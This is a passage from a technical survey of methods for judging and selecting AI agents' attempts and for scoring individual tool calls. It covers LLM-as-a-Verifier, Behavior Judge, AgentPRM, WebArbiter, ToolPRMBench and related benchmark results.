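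Shortening the record can remove evidence that a judge needs. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, took agent runs that a verifier had judged correctly and hid some of the detail. Merging several operations into one higher-level action led the verifier to give a wrong verdict or none in 31.0% of cases, and replacing part of the earlier history with a marker did so in 20.3%. Restoring the hidden detail recovered 85.5% of the lost judgments, so most of the failures came from missing evidence. A good summary would presumably lose less than a bare marker.

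### Reading a score from token probabilities

LLM-as-a-Verifier, the method that Kwok and colleagues propose, avoids ties by averaging the possible grades, weighted by their probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every possible grade before it writes one, and a plain judge reports only the most likely. Suppose a judge grades two flight attempts from 1 to 5. For the first, it gives grade 3 a probability of 15%, grade 4 45% and grade 5 40%. For the second, the probabilities are 30%, 60% and 10%. A plain judge would give both attempts a 4, but the average grades are 4.25 and 3.80, so the first attempt wins.

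The full score also averages over several criteria and repeated judgments:

$$R = \frac{1}{CK}\sum_{c,k}\big(n_1 P_{ck}(1) + n_2 P_{ck}(2) + \dots + n_G P_{ck}(G)\big)$$

Here $G$ is the number of possible grades, $C$ is the number of criteria, and $K$ is the number of repetitions. The usual settings are $G = 20$, $C = 3$ and $K = 8$. Each grade $g$ stands for a number $n_g$, and $P_{ck}(g)$ is the probability that the model assigns to grade $g$ in repetition $k$, after reading the task, the trajectory and criterion $c$. The grades are letters, so the program can read the probability of each one directly.

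The three criteria are whether the attempt meets every requirement of the task, whether the output has the expected form, and whether the logs and tool outputs are free of signs of failure. Each prompt contains two attempts and an instruction to grade both, so an attempt's score can depend on which other attempt it is paired with.

Kwok and colleagues measured how often Gemini 2.5 Flash scored a successful attempt above a failed one at the same task, using 200 trajectories from Terminal-Bench.

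| Change to the scoring | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 score token to 20 | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| From 1 repetition to 16 | 74.7% | 77.5% |
| From any one criterion to all three | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |

"One score token" presumably means the program read only the most likely grade, because a scale with a single grade could not rank anything. Repeating the judgment added less than three points, which fits Iyengar's finding that repeated judgments tend to share mistakes.

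### How much of the gain comes from breaking ties

In one Terminal-Bench task, query-optimize, the agent must speed up a slow database query without changing its output. In one attempt, the agent waited five minutes and three seconds for the original query to finish, compared its output with the new query's, and passed the benchmark's hidden test. In another, it stopped the original query after five minutes and two seconds. It then ran that query on a copy of the database, with indexes added to make it faster, and compared the result with the new query's output on the unmodified database. The indexes could change the order of tied rows, so this comparison didn't show that the queries were equivalent, and the attempt failed the hidden test.

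Gemini 2.5 Flash's output identified the flawed check but often described the difference between the attempts in mild terms, such as "slightly cleaner". Kwok and colleagues repeated the judgment 100 times with each kind of score.

| Score | Successful attempt higher | Tied | Failed attempt higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely grade, from 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Average grade, from 1 to 5 | 69 | 0 | 31 |
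| Average grade, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

The first row understates how often a selector would choose the successful attempt, because it would still have to pick one when the two tied. If it broke ties at random, it would choose correctly in 56 of the 100 runs, still well below 77. But this is a single pair of attempts, which Kwok and colleagues chose as an illustration.

The advantage disappears in another experiment by Kwok and colleagues once ties are broken at random. Token probabilities are unavailable for some models, including GPT-5.5, so they had GPT-5.5 write an analysis of two attempts and passed it to Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose token probabilities supplied the score. They compared this method with GPT-5.5's own whole-number grades. They counted ties as errors, and the fourth column below shows the results when ties are broken at random instead.

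| Judgments averaged | GPT-5.5's grades, ties counted as errors | Ties | GPT-5.5's grades, ties broken at random | Scores from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9% | 10.9% | 80.4% | 80.1% |
| 4 | 77.6% | 7.0% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| 16 | 79.1% | 5.0% | 81.6% | 81.2% |

The token probabilities broke these ties no better than chance. A selector has to pick something even in a tie, so its practical gain is smaller than the reported accuracies suggest.

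Token probabilities seem to carry information in some other settings. In a test with 500 pairs of robot videos, the method picked the video that showed more progress 87.4% of the time, compared with 70.8% for a plain judge based on the same model. Even if all the plain judge's errors were ties, breaking them at random would raise its accuracy only to 85.4%.

### Tournaments

A judge that compares attempts in pairs needs 190 comparisons to cover every pair of 20 attempts. A knockout tournament takes only 19 matches, although the judge may need to repeat each one several times. *Simple and Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposes such a tournament, which needs no separate verifier. It proves that the tournament's chance of failure shrinks towards zero as compute increases, provided the model sometimes solves the problem and judges pairs better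 than chance.

With only one judgment per match, a knockout is fragile. If a judge is right 78% of the time and only one of 16 attempts is correct, that attempt survives all four rounds just 37% of the time. Kwok and colleagues use a "pivot tournament", in which a single loss does not eliminate an attempt:

1. The program arranges the attempts in a random ring and compares each with its two neighbours. Every attempt comes first in one prompt and second in the other, which balances out any preference for the first position.
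2. The $k$ attempts with the best results become the pivots.
3. The program compares every other attempt with each pivot, and the pivots with one another.
4. The attempt with the best average result over all its comparisons wins.

A comparison does not produce a simple win or loss. The program rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 and credits attempt $i$ with

$$P(\tau_i \succ \tau_j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_i - R_j)}}$$

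of a win over attempt $j$, which gets the rest. Because the two scores differ by at most 1, this credit always lies between 0.27 and 0.73. It is close to a straight-line function of the difference in scores, so the tournament in effect ranks attempts by their average margin over their opponents.

For $N$ attempts and $k$ pivots, the number of comparisons is

$$N + k(N-k) + \binom{k}{2}$$

With 20 attempts and three pivots, this comes to 20 + 51 + 3 = 74 comparisons, compared with 190 for all pairs. The actual number is closer to 68, because the program doesn't repeat comparisons it made in the ring.

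Kwok and colleagues tested the schedule with 20 attempts at each of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. They compared it with V1, an earlier tournament method that concentrates on the most uncertain pairs.

| Method | Total comparisons | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | none | 52.6% |
| V1 | 7,000 | 65.9% |
| One pivot | 2,570 | 65.8% |
| Three pivots | 4,723 | 66.2% |
| Nine pivots | 9,630 | 67.1% |
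| All pairs | 13,111 | 67.4% |

Comparing all pairs instead of using one pivot took five times as many comparisons and gained 1.6 percentage points, or between one and two tasks. Most of the benefit came from having a judge at all. This was also true on SWE-bench Lite, where choosing with a plain judge that scored each attempt separately raised success from 23.5% to 29.7%, and the full method raised it to 33.0%.

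Comparisons also take a lot of compute. With three criteria and eight repetitions, each comparison takes 24 prompts, so 74 comparisons take 1,776. Every prompt contains two complete trajectories.

### Gains on agent tasks

In the main experiments, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among three or five attempts by stronger models.

| Benchmark and attempts | pass@1 | Delivered | Coverage | Share of headroom recovered |
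|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2, five by GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
| SWE-bench Verified, one each by three models | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |

The Terminal-Bench gain amounts to three of the 89 tasks. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) reported a similar improvement, from 81.8% to 86.4%, in an earlier version of the work posted in April, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent. On SWE-bench Verified, the 76.1% is the three models' average score. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 76.8% by itself, so adding two more models and a judge gained 1.4 points.

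On MedAgentBench, a set of medical tasks in a simulated patient-record system, the method raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 70.2% to 73.3% with five attempts. The judge received no medical training, and Kwok and colleagues used the same general procedure as for coding.

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) tested Kwok and colleagues' method again on Terminal-Bench 2.1, with five attempts at each of 89 tasks. At least one attempt passed on 86 tasks, and on 36 of those at least one also failed. With GPT-5.6 Luna writing its scores as text, the method chose a passing attempt on 74 tasks, including 24 of those 36. Kwok and colleagues' own result on the same attempts, using token probabilities from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, corresponds to about 78 tasks. The judges were different models, so token probabilities may not explain the higher result. A verifier that gathered its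 own evidence in a copy of the environment chose a passing attempt on 80 tasks.

Sun and colleagues also found that 77% of LLM-as-a-Verifier's scores for attempts at the mixed tasks lay between 0.45 and 0.55, and argue that its rankings depend on tiny differences. But if these scores are the tournament's average results, as their range suggests, the formula narrows the gaps between them. For example, an attempt that scores 0.9 against an opponent's 0.5 gets only 0.60 of a win. The method's choice of a failed attempt on 12 of the mixed tasks is better evidence of its weakness.

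### Scoring an attempt in progress

Kwok and colleagues also follow an attempt while it is still running by having the judge score the trajectory so far after each step. If this score tracked progress well, a search program could stop hopeless attempts early to save compute, or alert a person before the agent did any damage.

To test this, they computed the rank correlation between the step number and the score. This correlation is 1 if the score rises at every step and 0 if the score has no tendency to rise or fall. On Terminal-Bench, the average was 0.848 for successful attempts and 0.769 for failed ones. The score therefore usually rose over failed attempts too, almost as steadily as over successful ones, although they describe it as "largely flat" on attempts that stall or go wrong.

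A longer trajectory generally contains more finished work, so the score may rise even if the agent has made a fatal mistake. Rank correlation also ignores the size of the increase, so a score that rises from 0.30 to 0.35 can have the same correlation as one that rises from 0.1 to 0.9. In one of the paper's examples, the failed attempt's score stayed low after the agent had filled the disk with an unnecessary software package. A low score may therefore be a useful warning, but a rising score alone is weak evidence that an attempt will succeed.

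The flight agent's score would probably rise as the agent found the reservation, looked up flights and got the customer's consent. A drop after it cancelled the ticket and found the new flight full would come too late to prevent the cancellation.

### Describing what each action changed

Agents that operate a computer through its screen leave records that are mostly screenshots, and ten such records are far too much for one prompt. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes Behavior Judge, a two-stage method that starts by condensing the records. The company Simular first released it in October 2025.

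In the first stage, a model compares the screenshots from before and after each action and writes a short statement of what changed. For mouse actions, the program marks the pointer's position on the first screenshot and adds an enlarged section of the second, so that the model can see whether, for example, a click on "Save" worked. The program takes the second screenshot three seconds after the action to give slow pages time to load. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues call the statements, together with the first and last screenshots of the attempt, a behavior narrative.

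In the second stage, a judge reads the narratives of all the attempts in a single prompt and picks the best attempt. Asking the judge to support its choice with specific observations raised the success rate by about one point.

They tested the method mainly on XLANG's *OSWorld*, a set of 369 tasks in real desktop and web applications, each with a script that checks the result. They left out eight tasks that require Google Drive.

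| Agent's model | Single attempt | Behavior Judge, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 49.8% | 60.2% |
| GPT-5 | 62.6% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, five attempts each | | 72.6% |

The reported figures imply that at least one of the ten GPT-5 attempts succeeded on about 79% of tasks, so Behavior Judge recovered about 43% of the headroom. With GPT-5 Mini, a judge that graded each attempt separately from 1 to 5 and broke ties at random reached only 50.4%, barely better than a single attempt. Ties may explain much of this weak result, because two or more of the ten attempts often share the top grade on a five-point scale.

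Comparing the attempts seems to matter more than how the program describes them. With ten GPT-5 Mini attempts, the judge reached 55.0% when it compared short summaries, 56.0% with a few screenshots per attempt, and 56.8% with captions that described each screenshot on its own. All three beat the single attempt by at least five points, and the narratives scored 3.4 points higher than the captions. The screenshot version was at a disadvantage because the judge could take only about five images from each attempt.

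Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also compared judging all the attempts at once with judging them in pairs, with each winner compared to the next attempt. Judging all at once did better for every number of attempts from two to five. But with two attempts, both methods make a single comparison, and their results still differed by about two points (64.7% and 62.8%), so differences of that size may come from chance or from the wording of the prompts. A clearer advantage of judging all at once is that it takes only one call.

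The model that makes the final choice affected the success rate more than the model that writes the narratives. The open model Qwen3-VL-30B made all the attempts, and a single attempt succeeded 33.3% of the time. When Qwen also wrote the narratives and made the choice, the rate rose to 40.9%. It was 44.7% when GPT-5 wrote the narratives and Qwen chose, and 49.4% when Qwen wrote them and GPT-5 chose. Using Qwen for both jobs therefore gave less than half the improvement achieved with GPT-5 as the judge.

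Judging was cheap compared with running the agent. An attempt by GPT-5 cost about 72 cents, while generating narratives cost 11 cents and comparing ten of them cost 3 cents.

### Where Behavior Judge went wrong

The ten GPT-5 attempts included both successes and failures on 159 tasks, and Behavior Judge chose a successful attempt on 78.4% of them according to OSWorld's scripts. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues then inspected the roughly 35 choices the scripts marked wrong. They judged about two thirds of these to be correct, which raised the estimated accuracy to 92.8%. The scripts can mark a correct attempt wrong because a script may accept only one way of doing a task. The researchers did not inspect the choices the scripts marked right, so their review could only raise the figure.

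In eight of the twelve remaining failures, the model that wrote the narrative had misread the screen. For example, it reported that an agent had set a photo's color vibrancy to 17 when the setting was −17. Condensing the record can introduce errors like this, which give the judge a false account of what happened.

Agent S3, the agent in these tests, can either work through the screen or hand a job to a program that writes code. In the other four cases, it didn't notice that the code had already done the job and overwrote the result through the screen. The judge preferred these attempts because many visible actions make a fuller narrative than a single successful piece of code. *Aligning Agents via Planning* found a similar preference for extra tool calls.

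The judge's prompt may also have helped on this benchmark. It contains rules about closing Chrome's settings tab, preserving the layout of spreadsheets and choosing an attempt that reports an impossible task if no other attempt succeeds. The rules are sensible, but a user with different software would need different ones. But the method also raised success on two other benchmarks with three attempts each, from 50.2% to 56.6% on WindowsAgentArena and from 68.1% to 71.6% on AndroidWorld.

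### OSWorld since then

Behavior Judge's 72.6% was a record when it appeared, just above the human score of 72.36%. Agents have since passed it with a single attempt per task. In August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results, listed an agent from the company Intelligence Indeed first at 90.2%, followed by Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% with no extra agent software. Part of the improvement came from better software around the same model, since another agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 reached 76.3% with one attempt per task. Selecting among attempts added seven to ten points in 2025, but users who waited a few months could get more from a single attempt.

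A selector has little to gain on the original benchmark, where pass@1 is 90%. It has much more to gain on the successor, OSWorld 2.0, where the best result in Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) was 46.7% in early September, with partial credit for unfinished tasks. According to Steel, which also tracks the results, OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks that take people a median of 1.6 hours and require about 318 tool calls on average, compared with about 30 in the original. A judge would therefore have to work from records roughly ten times as long.

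### Small selectors and combined judges

A trained selector can avoid reading long records word by word. *TRACE* (2026) uses a small model to choose among search agents' attempts. The model works on embeddings, which represent pieces of text as lists of numbers, and on connections between attempts that found the same documents. Across three benchmarks and two agents, it averaged 78.6%, 3.1 points above a majority vote and 1.6 points above a 32-billion-parameter model that read all the attempts and wrote a new answer. The same trained selector worked for both agents, so a user may not need to retrain it for every new model. But search agents finish with short answers, so these results don't show that the selector would work for bookings or edited files.

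Another option is to combine several weak judges, most simply by counting their approvals, as Lifshitz and colleagues do. Counting brings back the problem of ties, because five judges can produce only six totals. LLM-as-a-Verifier's three criteria work like a small panel whose members give fine-grained scores.

When every judge's vote counts equally, weaker judges can also overrule the best one. Suppose one judge approves 90% of correct attempts and 20% of wrong ones, while two weaker judges each approve 60% of correct attempts and 40% of wrong ones. If the best judge rejects an attempt and the other two approve it, the attempt wins the vote. But if the judges err independently, the rejection multiplies the odds that the attempt is correct by 0.125 and the two approvals together multiply them by 2.25, so the odds fall to about 28% of their value before the votes. Like FUSE, Sun and colleagues'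 Weaver method addresses this by giving more reliable judges more weight.

However, judges that read the same record are unlikely to err independently. If the airline's software reports a successful booking that never reached the database, every judge will see the same confirmation, and no weighting of their votes can reveal the error.

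## Scoring single steps during tool use

A judge that reads finished attempts can't stop the flight agent from cancelling a ticket too early. To prevent that, a program needs a score for each proposed tool call before executing it. Process reward models provide such scores, but *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) notes that researchers built most of them for work without an environment, such as mathematics. A step in a proof is either valid or invalid, but a valid tool call can still achieve nothing, and a call that seems to lead away from the goal may turn out to be necessary.

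### What a step score should measure

Suppose the airline allows the agent to cancel and rebook, the customer has agreed, and the agent has found her reservation. The agent could now search for tomorrow's flights or cancel the ticket. The booking software would accept either call, so a score for correctness can't distinguish between them. A score for visible progress favours cancelling, because it completes one of the two changes she needs and searching completes neither.

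A better score for a step is the probability that the task will end well after it. Say there is an 80% chance that tomorrow's flight has a seat, and the agent carries out the remaining steps correctly 90% of the time. If the agent cancels the customer's ticket before searching, it can succeed only if there is a seat, so its chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. If it searches first, its chance is 90% whether or not there is a seat, because when there is none it can correctly leave the ticket alone and tell the customer.

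These two probabilities are the calls' Q-values, as defined earlier. If the agent would normally search 60% of the time and cancel 40%, the value of its current state is 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.72 = 0.828. Searching then has an advantage of 0.90 − 0.828 = +0.072, and cancelling has an advantage of 0.72 − 0.828 = −0.108.

Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, call the Q-value "promise" and the advantage "progress", and argue that a step score should capture both. Their example is an agent that must log in before it can post a comment. Opening the login page takes the agent away from the comment box, but it can't succeed without this step. An accurate Q-value already gives the step full credit. Promise and progress rank proposals from the same state identically, because progress is the Q-value minus a number that is the same for all of them. Progress can change a choice only when a search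 compares actions from different states, although it can also help in training.

A Q-value depends on the agent as well as the action, because agents differ in how well they recover from mistakes and build on good steps. A scorer trained on one agent's attempts may therefore be inaccurate for the same actions when another agent proposes them.

### Labels from repeated attempts

One way to estimate a Q-value, also used in mathematics, is to continue many times from a step and count the successes. Xi and colleagues tested this method with 16 continuations from every step, so labelling a single 20-step attempt would take 320 more runs. They labelled a step 1 if any continuation succeeded and 0 otherwise, a common practice that exaggerates the value of weak steps. If the agent has only a 10% chance of succeeding from a step, there is an 81% chance that at least one of 16 continuations succeeds,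 so the step usually gets the same label as one from which the agent nearly always succeeds.

The method also requires returning to earlier states, which *From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences* (2026) considers unworkable on live websites.

Xi and colleagues avoid branching by using temporal-difference learning, in which a model's later predictions help to correct its earlier ones. The agent makes 16 complete attempts at each task, and the environment reports whether each succeeded. Let $M_t$ be the model's current estimate after step $t$, and let $r$ be the result of an attempt that ends $K$ steps later. Ignoring discounting, the label for step $t$ works out as

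$$\hat{Q}_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\lambda^k M_{t+k} + \lambda^K r$$

With the paper's setting of $\lambda = 0.95$, the label for a step ten steps before the end is about 60% the actual result and 40% the model's own estimates. Those estimates are poor early in training, which adds errors to the labels. The actual result is also noisy, since a good step gets a low label if the agent makes an unrelated mistake later.

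Training penalises errors in the estimate and in its change from one step to the next. The second penalty accounts for progress, and removing it lowered performance. This penalty relies on the assumption that an action always has the same effect, which does not hold for the airline. If the agent cancels first and then happens to find a seat, the chance of success rises from 72% to 90%, and the next action is credited with an increase that came from luck.

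Xi and colleagues tested the scorer in a simulated shop (WebShop), a grid world with doors and keys (BabyAI) and a crafting game (TextCraft). The table gives scores for agents based on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. The agents used a beam search that kept eight partial attempts and tried eight actions from each.

| Method | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trained on expert attempts, no search | 46.0 | 67.4 | 29.8 |
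| Search with an outcome reward model | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Search with promise only | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| Search with AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

The advantage was large in two of the three environments. With an even smaller agent on WebShop, widening the beam from two to eight lowered the success rate with the outcome model from 19.5% to 8.0% and raised it with AgentPRM from 30.5% to 62.5%. Producing labels by repeatedly continuing from each step used 1.9 times as many tokens on WebShop and 2.8 times as many on BabyAI, and the resulting scorers did slightly worse. AgentPRM's labels need only ordinary attempts, but the beam search still relied on simulations that a program can reset.

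### Labels from demonstrations and written principles

Another way to make labels is to compare the actions taken at the same point in a successful and an unsuccessful attempt. *Web-Shepherd* (2025) introduced a large collection of such action pairs for web agents, along with a model that scores actions against a checklist of subgoals. In each pair, the preferred action comes from an expert's demonstration and the other from a rejected attempt. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) shows how to learn step scores from demonstrations alone, without any record of whether attempts succeeded.

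Demonstrations require no resets, but someone has to provide them, and an action that differs from the expert's isn't necessarily wrong. If the expert changed a flight by upgrading the ticket, cancelling and rebooking would look like a mistake even where the airline allows both. The actions in a pair can also be too easy to tell apart. *From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences* classifies only 24% of the pairs used to train a later scorer, WebArbiter, as "grounded minimal" contrasts, presumably pairs in which both actions fit the page and differ in one relevant respect. In the other pairs, a scorer can often pick the preferred action without understanding the task.

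*WebArbiter* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the scorer write down its criteria. The scorer reads the task, a text version of the page, the history and two proposed actions with the agent's reasons for them. It then writes principles for this choice, compares the actions against them and names the better one. OpenAI's o3, a stronger model, wrote example judgments with principles for 10,000 pairs, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to imitate them. On the remaining 20,000 or so pairs, reinforcement learning rewarded the Qwen model whenever its choice matched the label, which still came from demonstrations.

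The test set has 1,150 steps, each with one correct action and four wrong ones. The scorer passes a step only if it ranks the correct action above all four wrong ones. Its training pairs came from Mind2Web, so the test set's other three sources, including WebArena, were new to it.

| Scorer, based on Qwen2.5-7B | Mind2Web | WebArena | Average of four sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.2% | 42.8% | 42.8% |
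| Reinforcement learning only | 86.0% | 35.8% | 48.3% |
| Imitation without principles, then reinforcement learning | 94.3% | 41.5% | 55.2% |
| WebArbiter | 89.5% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

The version without principles did best on the familiar source but no better than the untrained model on WebArena. Principles mainly helped the scorer generalize to new sites. Prompted GPT-5 averaged 65.5%, and Web-Shepherd's 8-billion-parameter model averaged 43.3%.

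Zhang and colleagues then used the scorers to choose among five proposed actions at each step of WebArena-Lite tasks.

| Who chooses the action | GPT-4o-mini as agent | GPT-4o as agent |
|---|---|---|
| No choice, one proposal | 23.5% | 31.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.5% | 33.0% |
| Web-Shepherd | 34.3% | 40.7% |
| WebArbiter | 40.5% | 47.0% |

The rows are not fully comparable. Zhang and colleagues took the first and third from the Web-Shepherd paper, and the per-site success rates imply that those runs covered 165 tasks, compared with 155 for the other two. This doesn't affect the 14-to-16-point gap between GPT-4o-mini and WebArbiter as selectors, which shows that a trained 7-billion-parameter scorer can find good actions among proposals that a general model fails to sort.

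### Labels from a stronger model

A strong model can also label steps directly. Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-VERIFIER*, made training data for a coding-agent scorer this way:

1. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 produced 500 successful attempts at software tasks.
2. At each step, weaker and stronger models proposed five alternative actions, and the program removed near-duplicates.
3. The program carried out each remaining action from the same state and recorded what happened.
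4. GPT-5.6 read the history, the actions and their results, wrote a list of criteria and scored every action from 0 to 1.

This procedure produced 30,000 labelled actions. The teacher is given each action's immediate result, but the small model trained on its labels must predict that result. The procedure needs only one execution per action instead of 16 full continuations, but it requires a copy of the environment and many calls to an expensive model.

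The main risk is that the teacher may misjudge which step leads to success. In one case that Zou and colleagues analyse, an agent had to fix a function that mistook one kind of code repository for another. Two proposals edited the function immediately, while another first reran the reported examples. A teacher that saw only the proposals chose one of the edits. When it also saw their results, it chose the other edit, overlooking that some existing addresses had to keep working. Only a teacher that also wrote a checklist chose to rerun the examples first, which was the reference answer. This is a single illustrative case, but it shows that seeing an action's immediate result may not be enough to judge it.

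### ToolPRMBench

Benchmarks for step scorers already existed for web agents, but not for agents that call a wide range of other tools. Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) built one, *ToolPRMBench*, from four existing sets of tool-use tasks. Each of its nearly 1,000 cases contains the history of an attempt, descriptions of the tools, a correct next action and a plausible wrong one, so a scorer that guesses gets half of them right.

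Li and colleagues collected the wrong actions in two ways. For some cases, they stopped a reference solution at one step and had a model propose the next action. If the proposal differed from the reference in its tool or key arguments, they paired the two actions. This isolates single mistakes, but an agent also has to deal with the consequences of its earlier mistakes. For tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) and ToolSandbox, the researchers therefore let agents run freely and kept the failed attempts. An annotating model with access to a reference found the first wrong step in each attempt and wrote a corrected action.

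Three models (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) then voted on whether the supposedly correct action was better. Li and colleagues kept the cases all three approved, dropped those all three rejected and had people review some of the rest. On a sample of 100 verified cases, the models' decisions agreed with human judgment 96% of the time.

How direct a step looks is a poor guide to whether it is correct. In one case, a user wants to copy some files into a backup folder, and the agent has found them. Copying them immediately using their full paths is wrong because the copying tool works only within the current folder. The correct action is to change folders first.

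Li and colleagues tested 17 models. Three were their own scorers, which they trained from Qwen3-4B on 542 cases from BFCL and ToolSandbox.

| Scorer | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.3% | 82.5% | 44.1% | 83.7% | 74.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.5% | 93.0% | 45.9% | 70.0% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 63.5% | 66.2% | 30.1% | 37.8% | 49.4% |
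| Web-Shepherd, for web pages | 52.0% | 64.0% | 37.5% | 43.4% | 49.2% |
| Math-Shepherd, for mathematics | 59.3% | 33.6% | 53.0% | 57.7% | 50.9% |
| ToolPRM, trained to name the better action | 38.1% | 65.1% | 47.7% | 77.7% | 57.1% |
| ToolPRM, trained by reinforcement learning | 84.7% | 73.3% | 86.4% | 70.0% | 78.6% |

Scorers built for mathematics or web pages performed at about chance, so their skill at judging steps did not carry over to tool use. The tool-specific scorer trained by reinforcement learning had the highest average, but its lead over the large general models came entirely from BFCL. On the other three sets, it averaged 76%, against about 84% for GPT-5 and 85% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

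The BFCL results also raise doubts about the labels. GPT-5 helped to verify them but picked the labelled action in only 44% of cases, which is worse than chance. The verifying models were asked whether a particular action was better, and this wording may have biased them towards agreeing. One model wrote all the corrected actions in these cases, so a trained scorer could also have learned to recognise patterns typical of that model. Reinforcement learning did teach something more general, because accuracy on the two sets absent from training rose from about 65% to 79%. Training the same model only to name the better action lowered accuracy on those sets to about 52%.

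Li and colleagues tested whether benchmark accuracy predicts gains in search by using several models as selectors for best-of-eight on GTA and BFCL. More accurate selectors produced larger gains, and those with accuracy below 50% often made the agent worse than it was without search. However, the benchmark cases came from the same two task sets, so the relationship may be weaker for unfamiliar tools.

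Models with similar accuracy on pairs can also differ in accuracy when there are more options. In Zhang and colleagues' web tests, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both chose correctly in about 82% of pairs. When the correct action had to beat four wrong ones, GPT-4o-mini was right 57% of the time and GPT-5 66%.

### Values from a graph of tools

The tools themselves determine some of what a step scorer needs to know. For example, an agent can't book a flight without a flight number, which the search tool supplies. *ToolGraph as a Q-Function for Test-Time Scaling of Tool-Use Agents* (2026) stores such facts in a graph whose nodes are tools. An arrow from one tool to another means that the first can supply information the second needs. The method proposes arrows by matching one tool's declared outputs with another's required inputs. It also runs test queries with and without the earlier tool and has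 a model judge how much that tool contributed.

To turn the graph into a Q-value, the program keeps only the set $e$ of items the agent has, such as a customer number or a flight number. The goal is a tool that would complete the request, and a state has value 1 once the agent holds everything that tool requires. Leaving out a penalty for weak evidence, the value of a call $a$ is

$$Q(e,a) = \gamma\left[p_a V(e \cup O_a) + (1-p_a)V(e)\right]$$

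Here $p_a$ is the estimated chance that the call works, $O_a$ is what it supplies, $V$ is the value of the best call available in a state, and $\gamma = 0.95$ makes longer routes worth slightly less.

In the earlier choice between searching and cancelling, the goal tool books a flight, and the agent lacks only a flight number. If the search works 90% of the time, its value $x$ satisfies $x = 0.95(0.9 + 0.1x)$, so $x$ is about 0.945. Cancelling supplies nothing the booking tool needs, so the agent still has to search afterwards, and the value of cancelling is 0.95 × 0.945, or about 0.898. Searching therefore scores higher in the graph.

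Cancelling scores lower, however, only because it delays the booking by one step. The calculation assumes that tool calls only add information, so it ignores the loss of the ticket. A search for the wrong date would also score 0.945, because the graph describes tools but not the arguments the agent gives them.

The results show the effect of ignoring arguments. The experiments tested three agent models on each of two benchmarks, ToolComp and τ²-Bench. In every version with a graph, the agent saw suggested calls and made the final choice itself.

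| Source of the suggestions | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 63.6% |
| Similarity between request and tool description | 60.9% |
| Graph, ranked by connection to the request | 62.7% |
| Graph, Q-value by the formula | 59.9% |
| Graph, Q-value from a small trained network | 58.0% |
| Graph and formula, with a language model scoring each call | 71.0% |

The formula did worse than giving no suggestions. The language-model scorer, which also received the arguments, the conversation and the airline's policy as input, beat the plain graph ranking in all six settings.

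The experiment doesn't show how much the graph contributed to that gain, because no test used the same scorer without the graph. Some evidence suggests the contribution was small. Giving the scorer an average of 7 arrows per decision instead of 160 lowered success on τ²-Bench only from 65.8% to 64.4%, and two runs of the same configuration differed by 0.6 points. Reducing the proposed actions from four to one lowered success by 5.3 points. The airline's part of the graph has only seven arrows among its 14 tools, so it can't help the flight agent much.

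Building the τ²-Bench graph took about 8,300 model calls and 8.8 million tokens. That is 88,000 tokens for each of the 100 test tasks, on top of about 155,000 per task for running the agent and scorer. A company with many more requests would use far fewer tokens per request to build the graph. But the test queries execute real tools, which is risky when a tool can cancel or charge something.

### Scoring a call before and after it runs

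*ToolTree* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) scores each tool call twice during a Monte Carlo tree search. Before a call runs, a language model judges whether it is likely to help, and the program drops unpromising calls. After a call runs, a model judges its result, and the program stops exploring from poor results. Across four tool-use benchmarks, the method gained about 10% on average over the best earlier planning methods and had the largest gain per second of running time.

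For the flight agent, the scores before and after a call would complement each other when the call is harmless. A search for tomorrow's flights looks promising beforehand, and if the result shows no seats, the later score can redirect the agent. If the call cancels a booking, the later score comes too late to prevent a mistake.

### Checking only some steps

Most of an agent's steps are routine, and generating and comparing alternatives at every step takes a lot of compute. In Zou and colleagues' method, the agent proposes one action and the small scorer rates it. If the score is above a threshold, the program carries out the action. Otherwise, the agent proposes two more actions and the scorer picks the best of the three.

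A pilot study showed that which steps are checked matters more than how many. Checking every fifth step lowered the success rate of an agent based on MiniMax-M2.7 from 75.5% to 75.0%. Checking only the 4% of steps where the agent was about to declare its work finished raised it to 76.6%. These were single runs, so the order of the closer results means little.

In the main experiment, two agents worked on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Costs are relative to the same agent without checking.

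| Method | MiniMax-M2.7 solved | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 75.5% | 1.00 | 72.6% | 1.00 |
| Choice among three complete attempts | 75.9% | 3.50 | 74.3% | 4.19 |
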